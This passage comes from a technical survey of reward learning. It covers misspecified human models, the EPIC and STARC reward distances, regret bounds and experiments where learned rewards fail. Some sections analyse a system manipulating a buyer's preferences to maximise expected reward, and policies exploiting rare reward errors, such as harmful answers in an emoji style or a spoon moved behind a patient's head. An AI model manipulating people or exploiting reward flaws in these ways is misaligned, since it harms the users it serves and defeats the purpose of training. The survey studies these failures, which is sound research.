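With ten experts, starting from zero gave the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

This procedure assumes that most of the experts who give consistent answers are reliable. That is plausible if the others are a few saboteurs, but less so if most people share a bias, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones. The algorithm could then treat the answers of the few who check the facts as reversed. If the model is right and the data determine everything except the sign, one comparison with a known correct answer would determine the sign, whichever group is larger.

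### How wrong a behavioural model can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes are harmless. Suppose an algorithm assumes one behavioural model, but the demonstrator follows another. The mistake is harmless if every reward the algorithm could infer has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter test requires the inferred and true rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

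Assuming that people act optimally leaves no room for mistakes. An observer who assumes this has to treat an occasional slip as evidence that two actions are equally good. If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model still works for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. Random slips are therefore harmless, but the model fails if a bias makes a wrong action the most common one. Under the stricter test, the model can be wrong only about the noise level.

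None of the standard models tolerates even a tiny mistake about the environment or the discount factor. Suppose Omar is the agent in the earlier two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who thinks it is 0.89 could infer this reward:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 21 |
| A to B | 1 | 200 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −179 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, the learned reward predicts Omar's behaviour perfectly, including how often he makes each mistake. Staying in A forever is then worth 21/0.11, or about 191, which is less than the 200 for moving to B. But with the correct factor of 0.9, staying in A is worth 210, so a planner that used the learned reward with the correct factor would keep Omar in A forever, where he gets nothing.

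This example is a worst case. The learned reward contains a potential-shaping term of 200. With this error in the discount factor, the reward would be harmless if that term were below 100. A planner that repeated the observer's mistake would also send Omar to B, because the errors would cancel. The theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they don't show how often large errors occur.

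Small errors in the observed policy can be just as misleading. If Omar hardly cares where he goes and moves to B 50.1% of the time, an observer who estimates 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate rely on rewards close to zero in their proof, and they suggest excluding such rewards or fixing the reward's size in advance.

### Learning how people choose

An observer could try to learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person could still be minimising the negative of each reward. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

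Suppose a university pays students to finish short assignments on time, and we assume they want the money. We can then measure how much they underestimate the work, and correct for this when we interpret a missed deadline for a paper. But the correction fails if students make different mistakes when they write papers, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that biases probably vary between tasks.

Their method uses a neural network to predict what a person will do, given a description of a task and a reward. If the rewards for some tasks are known, they first train the network on those tasks, then keep it fixed and adjust the rewards in the other tasks until its predictions match the person's behaviour. If no rewards are known, they push the network towards optimal planning while it learns.

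They tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing exact planning with a neural network. Better networks than those of 2019 might reduce that loss, but the method would still need one of the two further assumptions.

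A person's bias can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from this choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

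### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people are mostly competent, and argue that reward learning has to build them in.

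The engineer's choice of assumptions matters. Suppose Ines buys a watch after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Her behaviour fits a rational buyer who wants the watch, but it also fits someone whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. A machine that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose serving her original preferences is worth 10. Changing her preferences is worth 1,000 if the new ones count, because they are easy to satisfy, and 9 if only the old ones count. With a 1% chance that the new ones count, changing them is worth 0.01 · 1,000 + 0.99 · 9 = 18.9 on average. This is more than 10, so a machine that maximises expected reward would change them.

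Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is better. Each reward is the negative of the other, and both fit her call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate its chances. But we would have to know what its variables stood for, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

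With a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, most people would conclude that she wants him to win. She might instead want the money and wrongly believe that folding will win it, but most people would dismiss this explanation because they assume she understands the game.

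## Distances between rewards and the guarantees they give

An experimenter who programs a simulated person knows the true reward and can compare it directly with the learned one. A useful comparison would give a number that is near zero when the differences are harmless and large when they could change what a system does. Ideally, the number would also give an upper bound on how much true reward a system could lose by following the learned one.

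### Why subtraction fails

The obvious way to measure the distance between two rewards is to take the square root of the sum of their squared differences at every step, but this doesn't show how differently they rank policies. In the earlier two-state example, potential shaping changed the rewards for the four steps from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 10, 0 and −10. These two rewards are 13.5 apart but rank all policies in the same order. A reward of 0.01 for each step into B and a reward of −0.01 for the same steps are only 0.03 apart, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that both problems are general, because multiplying a reward by a positive number changes its distance from other rewards without changing its ranking of policies.

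Researchers have usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe how this can make a good reward look bad because training failed, or a bad reward look good because the test environment never exposes the error. For example, suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C instead of B.

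### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which doesn't require training a policy. The first step removes potential shaping. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions, and draw two states S and S′ and an action A independently from them. Then replace each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ·E[R(S, A, S′)].

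The two middle terms use the average reward for leaving each state. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s fall by 1, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

If both states in the two-state example are equally likely, the average reward for leaving either state is 0.5 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, it is 5 for A and −5 for B. The formula then gives the same result for both rewards.

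| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which does not depend on their scale. The correlation is taken over steps drawn from a coverage distribution, which determines how much each step counts. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

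Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. Suppose the coverage distribution gives every step at least 1/K of the probability that the best policy under either reward gives it at any time. Then

regret ≤ 16·K·‖R‖·(EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. The bound applies to any environment for which K is large enough, including environments that nobody has tested. However, it can be very loose. If we give all combinations of state, action and next state in the two-state example equal weight, K is 8. Taking ‖R‖ as the root mean square of the rewards, the bound is then about 905 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below 0.011.

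The choice of coverage matters because a correlation can miss errors in steps to which it gives little weight. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared rewards learned from simulated data with a reward called Mirage, which they designed to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot beyond the wall and off the best path to the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

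| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. The distances predicted the returns of the three learned rewards both before and after the researchers moved the wall. But Mirage appeared to be the best of the four when the coverage came from random or expert behaviour alone, because neither often reaches the misleading spot. Its error showed up when the coverage came from the mixture, but an experimenter who hadn't designed the error might not know which mixture to use.

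### STARC

EPIC removes potential shaping but leaves redistribution over successor states, which also has no effect on decisions while the environment stays the same. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes both. Each member has three steps:

- Canonicalise: turn all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution into a single representative.
- Normalise: divide the result by its size, for example the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies.
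- Measure: calculate an ordinary distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of each state under that policy, and S′ now follows the environment's actual transition probabilities. This is the amount by which action a does better than the fixed policy. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and any shaping cancels because it changes V as well. In the two-state example, going to B gets 0.5 and going to A gets −0.5, under both the original and the shaped reward.

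The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also wanted it to limit regret from above and below. Let J₁(π) be the true return of a policy π and J₂(π) its learned return. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with another policy π₂ that does at least as well under the learned reward, so J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). If d is the distance between the rewards, the two requirements are:

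- Upper bound: for every such pair of policies, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.
- Lower bound: for at least one such pair, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.

The positive constants U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, measured as a share of the largest possible loss. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, some change of policy that looks acceptable under the learned reward would do harm.

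The proof of the upper bound starts from the fact that if two rewards differ by at most δ at every step, any policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Replacing π₁ with a policy that does at least as well under one reward can therefore lower the return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. The rest of the proof shows that canonicalising and normalising the rewards change this limit only by constant factors.

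Any two distances that satisfy both requirements are within constant factors of each other, because both must track the same worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But the theorems don't guarantee that the constants are small, so two such distances can still differ greatly in usefulness.

### The bus under both distances

An observer who sees Ines take a bus that is equally likely to go to the lake or the quarry can't tell whether she values them at 1 each or at 5 and −3. We can calculate the EPIC distance between these two rewards by treating the trip as one decision with a discount factor of 0, where the three places (home, lake and quarry) are equally likely and so are the two actions (staying and taking the bus). The average reward over the six combinations of action and destination that start at home is 1/3 in both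 cases. Subtracting it leaves 2/3 for each bus trip under the first reward, and 14/3 for the lake and −10/3 for the quarry under the second. The other four combinations become −1/3 under both. The correlation between the adjusted rewards is 0.2, so the distance is 0.63.

The STARC distance depends on how often the bus goes to the quarry. If it goes there half the time, the bus has the same average value under both rewards, so the distance is zero. If it goes there 90% of the time, the rewards favour opposite choices. Halving the STARC distance between normalised rewards of length 1 puts it on the same scale as EPIC.

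| | 50% quarry | 90% quarry |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 |
| Worst loss, as a share of the possible loss | 0% | 100% |

STARC gives the right answer for each route if the experimenter uses that route's transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this requirement a meaningful limitation, because an experimenter can use the probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used, or estimate the distance from samples. That doesn't help if the future environment is unknown. Ines would get no warning about the new route from a STARC distance of zero on the old one, whereas the EPIC distance of 0.63 shows that the rewards differ in some way that could matter elsewhere.

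However, a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. Suppose Ines values the lake at 101 and the quarry at −99, and the learned values are 99 and −101. The EPIC distance is only 0.008. With even odds, the bus is worth 1 to her but −1 under the learned reward, so software using the learned reward would keep her at home, and she would lose everything she could have gained. Skalse and colleagues use the same construction to prove that EPIC has no upper bound like STARC's. They take two tiny opposite rewards and add the same large redistribution to both. The shared part dominates the correlation but doesn't affect any decision.

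They also prove that EPIC does satisfy

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖ · (EPIC distance),

with the same U for all transition probabilities. The two results are compatible because ‖R₁‖ can be huge while the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. Ines loses only 1, which is little compared with rewards of around 100, but it is all she could have gained on that route. Skalse and colleagues argue that the second comparison is the one that matters. For a single known environment, that seems right. But the two rewards in this example lead to different choices only if the chance of the quarry is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Someone who doesn't know where the bus will go next could reasonably treat them as almost the same.

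EPIC gives no lower bound on regret either. Ines should always take the bus, whatever the odds, whether she values the lake at 3 and the quarry at 1 or the other way round. The two rewards rank her policies identically on every route, yet their EPIC distance is 0.52. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound in arbitrary environments, because if the next state were random whatever the agent did, even opposite rewards would cause no regret.

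Skalse and colleagues measured how well the distances correlate with regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC that uses the formula above. The choice of norm also had a large effect, and one combination of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's first step to 0.05. In a simulation of a robot arm, where distances had to be estimated from samples, the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was estimated at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, but the bounds would be of little use with an error that large.

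### Policies as points, rewards as directions

STARC has a geometric interpretation. Each policy can be represented by the expected discounted number of times it takes each possible step. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per step, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that step. The reward therefore acts as a direction, and the return measures how far the policy's point lies in that direction.

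Some changes to the reward are perpendicular to the space that the polytope occupies, so they change every policy's return by the same amount. Canonicalising removes those changes, and normalising removes differences in length. The two rewards can then differ only in direction, and every STARC distance between them is within constant factors of the angle between their directions.

Gambles over three options show this in two dimensions. Each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are A, B and C. Ines values the options at 3, 2 and 0, and Omar at 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting each person's average gives (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) for Ines and (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) for Omar, and the angle between these directions is about 22°. If we move a gamble slightly in a random direction within the triangle, Ines and Omar disagree 12% of the time (22/180) about whether the change is an improvement. For example, they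 disagree about moving from B towards a coin toss between A and C.

The angle also determines how much harm the disagreement can do. Moving at right angles to Omar's direction makes no difference to him, but it can make Ines worse off in proportion to the sine of the angle. The proof of the lower bound uses this idea. The polytope contains a small ball, so there are always two policies on opposite sides of the ball that are equally good under the learned reward but not under the true one. In the triangle, the worst case takes Ines from B to a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C. Omar values both B and the gamble at 1, but Ines loses 1 out of a possible 3.

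### Low error on the training data

STARC distances cover every step an agent could take, but a training algorithm measures a learned reward's average error on the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues ask when a low average error guarantees low regret. For a given error ε and regret limit L, they call a data distribution safe if every learned reward with average error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure error as a share of the true reward's range, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

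A sufficiently low error always works if the data cover every state and action. Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper gives the condition

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · D_min · L,

where D_min is the share of the data for the rarest combination of state and action. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

Suppose a chatbot gets a dangerous request. It can refuse, which has a true reward of 1, or give a harmful answer in one of 1,000 styles, each with a true reward of 0. Half of the training data is refusals, and the other half is spread evenly over the harmful styles, so each style makes up 0.05%. An average error below 0.035% guarantees a regret below 100%, and an error below 0.0035% guarantees a regret below 10%.

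Now suppose the learned reward is exactly right except for one style, which it scores at 1.01. In Fluri's example, the style is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Only one in 2,000 answers in the data has this style, so the average error is about 0.05%. Optimisation changes that frequency, because the best policy under the learned reward always gives the harmful answer in this style. Its regret is therefore 100%, and the average error on its own answers is 101%.

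Fluri and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever some bad policy uses only actions that together make up less than ε of the data. Collecting different data may not help. If there are 1,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of any dataset, so if the permitted error is 0.1%, every data distribution is unsafe. The same is true whenever there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common.

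A distance with broader coverage would detect the error, since the true and learned rewards in this example are about 45° apart when every answer counts equally. An EPIC distance calculated on the training data would be small, but K would be about 2,000, so the EPIC bound would guarantee little. Both K and D_min in effect measure how rare a step can be in the data and still become common after optimisation.

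### What regularisation changes

Regularisation, such as the usual penalty for moving a language model away from its reference model, makes it harder to exploit a rare error. Suppose the reference model produces answers in the same proportions as the training data, and the penalty has a weight of 1. A score of 1.01 for the emoji style would then hardly change how often the trained model uses it. For the model to use it 99% of the time, the score would have to be 12.8, which would raise the average error from 0.05% to 0.64%.

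But this protection weakens as the style gets rarer. If the style made up one answer in a million, it would need a score of 19, and the average error would be only 0.002%. The score needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the style's rarity, while the style's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its frequency. Fluri and colleagues prove that regularised training remains unsafe when everything that some worst possible policy does has a low enough probability in the data. They prove a similar result for the usual method of training language models on comparisons, if the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad reply for every prompt. They consider this condition likely to hold in practice, because a language model assigns most of its probability to a tiny fraction of possible replies.

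Regularised training also has a positive guarantee. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy is better than the reference policy, unless the penalty is so strong that the reference policy would be the best choice even under the true reward. As with the unregularised result, the required error may be too small to reach.

Under these theorems, a data distribution is unsafe if even one bad learned reward fits it, however unlikely an algorithm is to learn that reward. A neural network that has learned to reject harmful answers in 999 styles will often reject them in another style. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and that nobody knows how many real failures have this cause. He suggests the results may help explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers it would normally refuse.

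### What a limited number of comparisons allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a limited set of comparisons can improve a policy on average. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given reply relevant with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most a distance b from the reference policy, where b is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain in true reward over the reference policy is then at most

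σ · √(2 · min{b, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M comes from the number of replies the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so however the developer processes the comparisons, they can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ·√(2·log N) above the average.

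For example, with 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, about 600 compared replies are relevant to each prompt, and the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit to only 4.2. Letting the policy move further than about 6.4 from the reference policy cannot raise the limit, so the researchers recommend that b grow in line with log(pM).

They also show that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves at least a fixed fraction of this limit, even with logistic mistakes. That proof uses an ideal learned reward, which scores each reply at its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a reward harder cannot reduce the expected true reward, so the analysis limits the benefits of optimisation but doesn't explain why optimisation can do damage. The analysis also assumes that the rewards of different replies are independent. A real reward model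 can use what it learns about one reply to score similar ones, so this limit need not apply to it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a large reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used each to choose the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward. For the smallest model and error-free comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and for the same model with noisy comparisons it fitted slightly better than √(log M). The evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the growth may partly reflect a greater variety of prompts.

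### When the true reward is missing

EPIC and STARC distances require both rewards to be known, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Fluri and colleagues' exact test for a safe data distribution also requires the true reward. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on further comparisons instead, but this check is again limited by what those comparisons cover.

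Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward learned from a much larger dataset as a stand-in for the true reward. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. This saves effort when the true reward is hard to evaluate, but someone still has to show that the stand-in is within 0.05 of it.

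They also suggest comparing reward models from different methods or data, reasoning that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if wrong models would make different mistakes. But if the models all learned from Ines's rankings of A, B and C, they could agree perfectly on Omar's numbers.

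## Experiments with learned rewards

A learned reward can be wrong even when the data are provably sufficient. Suppose Ines prefers B to C, but an algorithm trained on her error-free comparisons of A, B and C scores C above B. If the data include her answer about B and C, the training went wrong. If nobody has asked her about that pair, the algorithm needs more data. But if it ranks all three options correctly and scores B too close to C, neither better training nor more rankings will help, because rankings don't show how much she prefers one option to another. Any of these mistakes could make a system fail, so experimenters need extra checks to tell which one they have found.

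### Training a new policy from scratch

In many experiments, the algorithm learns a reward and trains a policy at the same time. The policy produces clips of behaviour, a judge compares them, the algorithm updates the reward, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually report how well this policy performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a stricter test, in which the researchers froze the final reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch and measured the new policy's true return.

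One of the tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its speed and the effort it uses. A simulated judge with logistic noise made 2,000 comparisons. The researchers kept this number fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse.

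The researchers suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little evidence about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy needs that evidence because it starts out behaving badly, while the original policy already behaves well. This remains a hypothesis, and longer training did not have the same effect in a small grid.

Another grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the true reward was for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so a neural network could give that room high rewards by accident. When the researchers used a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks gave accidental high rewards in different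 places, so averaging reduced them.

This failure happened because the comparisons covered too little of the second room. The ambiguities in the proofs don't explain it. The judge followed the assumed model exactly, and with enough varied clips its answers would have determined the reward up to a constant for each step, which doesn't affect the best policy in a grid with no exit. Reinforcement learning didn't cause the failure either, because the researchers calculated the new policies directly from the learned rewards.

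### Rewards that use the wrong features

A learned reward can predict new comparisons well and still lead to useless behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robot arms that reached for a target, fed a patient with a spoon or scratched an itch on a patient's arm. For each task they learned a reward from 52,326 error-free comparisons, then trained some policies on it and others on the true reward.

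| Task (test accuracy) | Reward used in training | Learned return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (96.6%) | Learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding (97.6%) | Learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching (92.8%) | Learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

The high test accuracy shows that the network had learned to predict comparisons of this kind. The policies trained on the learned reward also scored higher on it than the successful policies did, so reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was wrong.

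In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if it is behind. The true reward includes a distance penalty, −|d|, but the network learned something closer to −d. The expressions −|d| and −d are equal when the spoon is in front. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true value is −20 and the learned value is 20, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the arm learned to spin.

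Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% for feeding, but only from 4% to 10% for reaching and from 0% to 1% for scratching. However, the largest dataset came from only 324 runs of each robot, because the researchers compared every run with every other. More comparisons of the same runs cannot show that putting a spoon behind someone's head is bad if none of them includes it.

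Training on HalfCheetah failed for a different reason. With 780 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than a good policy did (1,608 against 1,101), so the reward ranked the two policies wrongly. With 52,326 comparisons, the trained policy earned much less of the learned reward than the good policy (191 against 816). The larger dataset produced a reward that ranked the two policies correctly, but reinforcement learning failed to find the better one.

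Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, on the training data and on the behaviour of policies trained with reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on policies' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

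The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data, but further from it in the states the policies visited. The same happened with the larger network. In theory, logistic noise should help by revealing the strength of preferences, but this requires many answers about similar pairs. With limited data, the noise made the policies worse. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

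More data cannot fix a reward model that lacks the necessary inputs. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. In the scratching task, the network had all the relevant inputs but didn't learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch.

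This problem remains even when the reward labels are exact. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to reproduce the true reward for each step of an expert's behaviour. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true reward on the training steps but was calculated differently. In a modified grid, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal, earning a true return of zero.

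### Recovering a language model's training reward

Learned rewards can also be tested on language models trained by reinforcement learning, because the experimenter knows the reward used in training. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward from the models' outputs.

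They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one. They then looked for a weighted sum of the original model's internal features that scored the non-toxic output in each pair higher. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. New language models trained on these rewards did as well as or better than before on toxicity tests.

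These results show that the recovered rewards are useful for reducing toxicity, but not that they are the same as the original reward. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original classifier. A perfect copy would have had the same accuracy, so they must differ from it somewhere. The method also relied on outputs that the researchers had already sorted by toxicity, which an auditor who didn't know the purpose of the training could not have done.

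Joselowitz and colleagues deal with ambiguity by preferring a reward that separates the two kinds of output by a wide margin. Like Ng and Russell's criteria, this picks one of the rewards that fit but gives no evidence that it is the right one. Someone with access to both models' probabilities could do better if training had reached the best policy for the usual objective. The formula behind direct preference optimisation would then give the reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. If training had stopped short of that optimum, the formula would give a distorted reward.

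Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. They report that the distribution narrows as they update it over several rounds of evidence. They use the remaining uncertainty to find prompts where the recovered reward is unreliable, and they also check that reward for misleading shortcuts. In their tests on a detoxified language model, training with the reward from the narrowed distribution reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward.

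Keeping a distribution over possible rewards can help separate a shortage of data from non-identification. Suppose an observer starts with a wide range of possible scores for two cooking replies. More comparisons between the replies will narrow the range for the difference between their scores, but the range for the prompt's free constant will stay as wide as it began. Uncertainty that stops shrinking therefore suggests that the observer needs a different kind of evidence. But assumptions can also remove uncertainty. Fixing the constant at zero eliminates its range without any data, and if the observer misunderstands how people choose, the distribution can narrow around the wrong reward.

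### Equally accurate reward models

Without a true reward to compare against, researchers can train several reward models on the same data and see where they differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, then trained five reward models from each, varying the seed again.

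On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and 69.2% on comparisons of an assistant's replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The researchers then gave the models 16 new outputs for each prompt and recorded which one each model scored highest. Two models with different pretraining chose different outputs more than half the time, for both tasks and all sizes. Random choices would have differed 94% of the time, so the models agreed much more often than chance. When they disagreed, the outputs they chose may have been about equally good.

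But each model gave its own choices higher scores than the other models did. Selection alone can produce this gap. Suppose 16 replies are equally good, and a model's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning reply will score about 1.8 above its true value on average, while a model with different errors would typically score it no higher than the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining overestimated some of the same replies, and that scores still differed between larger models. Reinforcement learning increased these differences, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was small.

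The free constant for each prompt doesn't explain these disagreements, because it can't change which reply has the highest score. The researchers also discouraged arbitrary constants during training by penalising models when the scores of the two replies in a pair had a sum far from zero. Since the models differed only in their random seeds, the data were compatible with rewards that led to different choices. This doesn't prove that the same disagreements would remain with unlimited comparisons that covered the replies a policy eventually writes.

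Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, particularly if their pretraining differed, but some errors occurred in every model. Assistants trained on the combined scores overused formulaic answers, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy.

Reward models can also give the same reply very different scores without disagreeing about preferences. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and found that their scores for one reply about who created Superman varied widely. This alone doesn't show that their preferences differ, because the models may differ only by a constant added to the score of every reply to that prompt. To rule this out, we have to compare the models' score gaps between replies to the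 same prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues make training more cautious by restricting changes to the policy more where the models' scores vary more. In a simulated choice between three options, ordinary training had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random, compared with 0.15% for the cautious method. Part of the protection comes from changing the policy less, since their theorem allows the cautious method no larger a change than the ordinary one. The method could also restrict useful changes on prompts where only the free constant varies, unless the developer first subtracts each model's average score for the prompt.

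Other errors come from the way reward models learn. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the standard Bradley–Terry training procedure. If h₁ and h₂ are the network's internal features for the preferred reply and the other one, and d is the gap between their scores, the size of the update to the final layer is

(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

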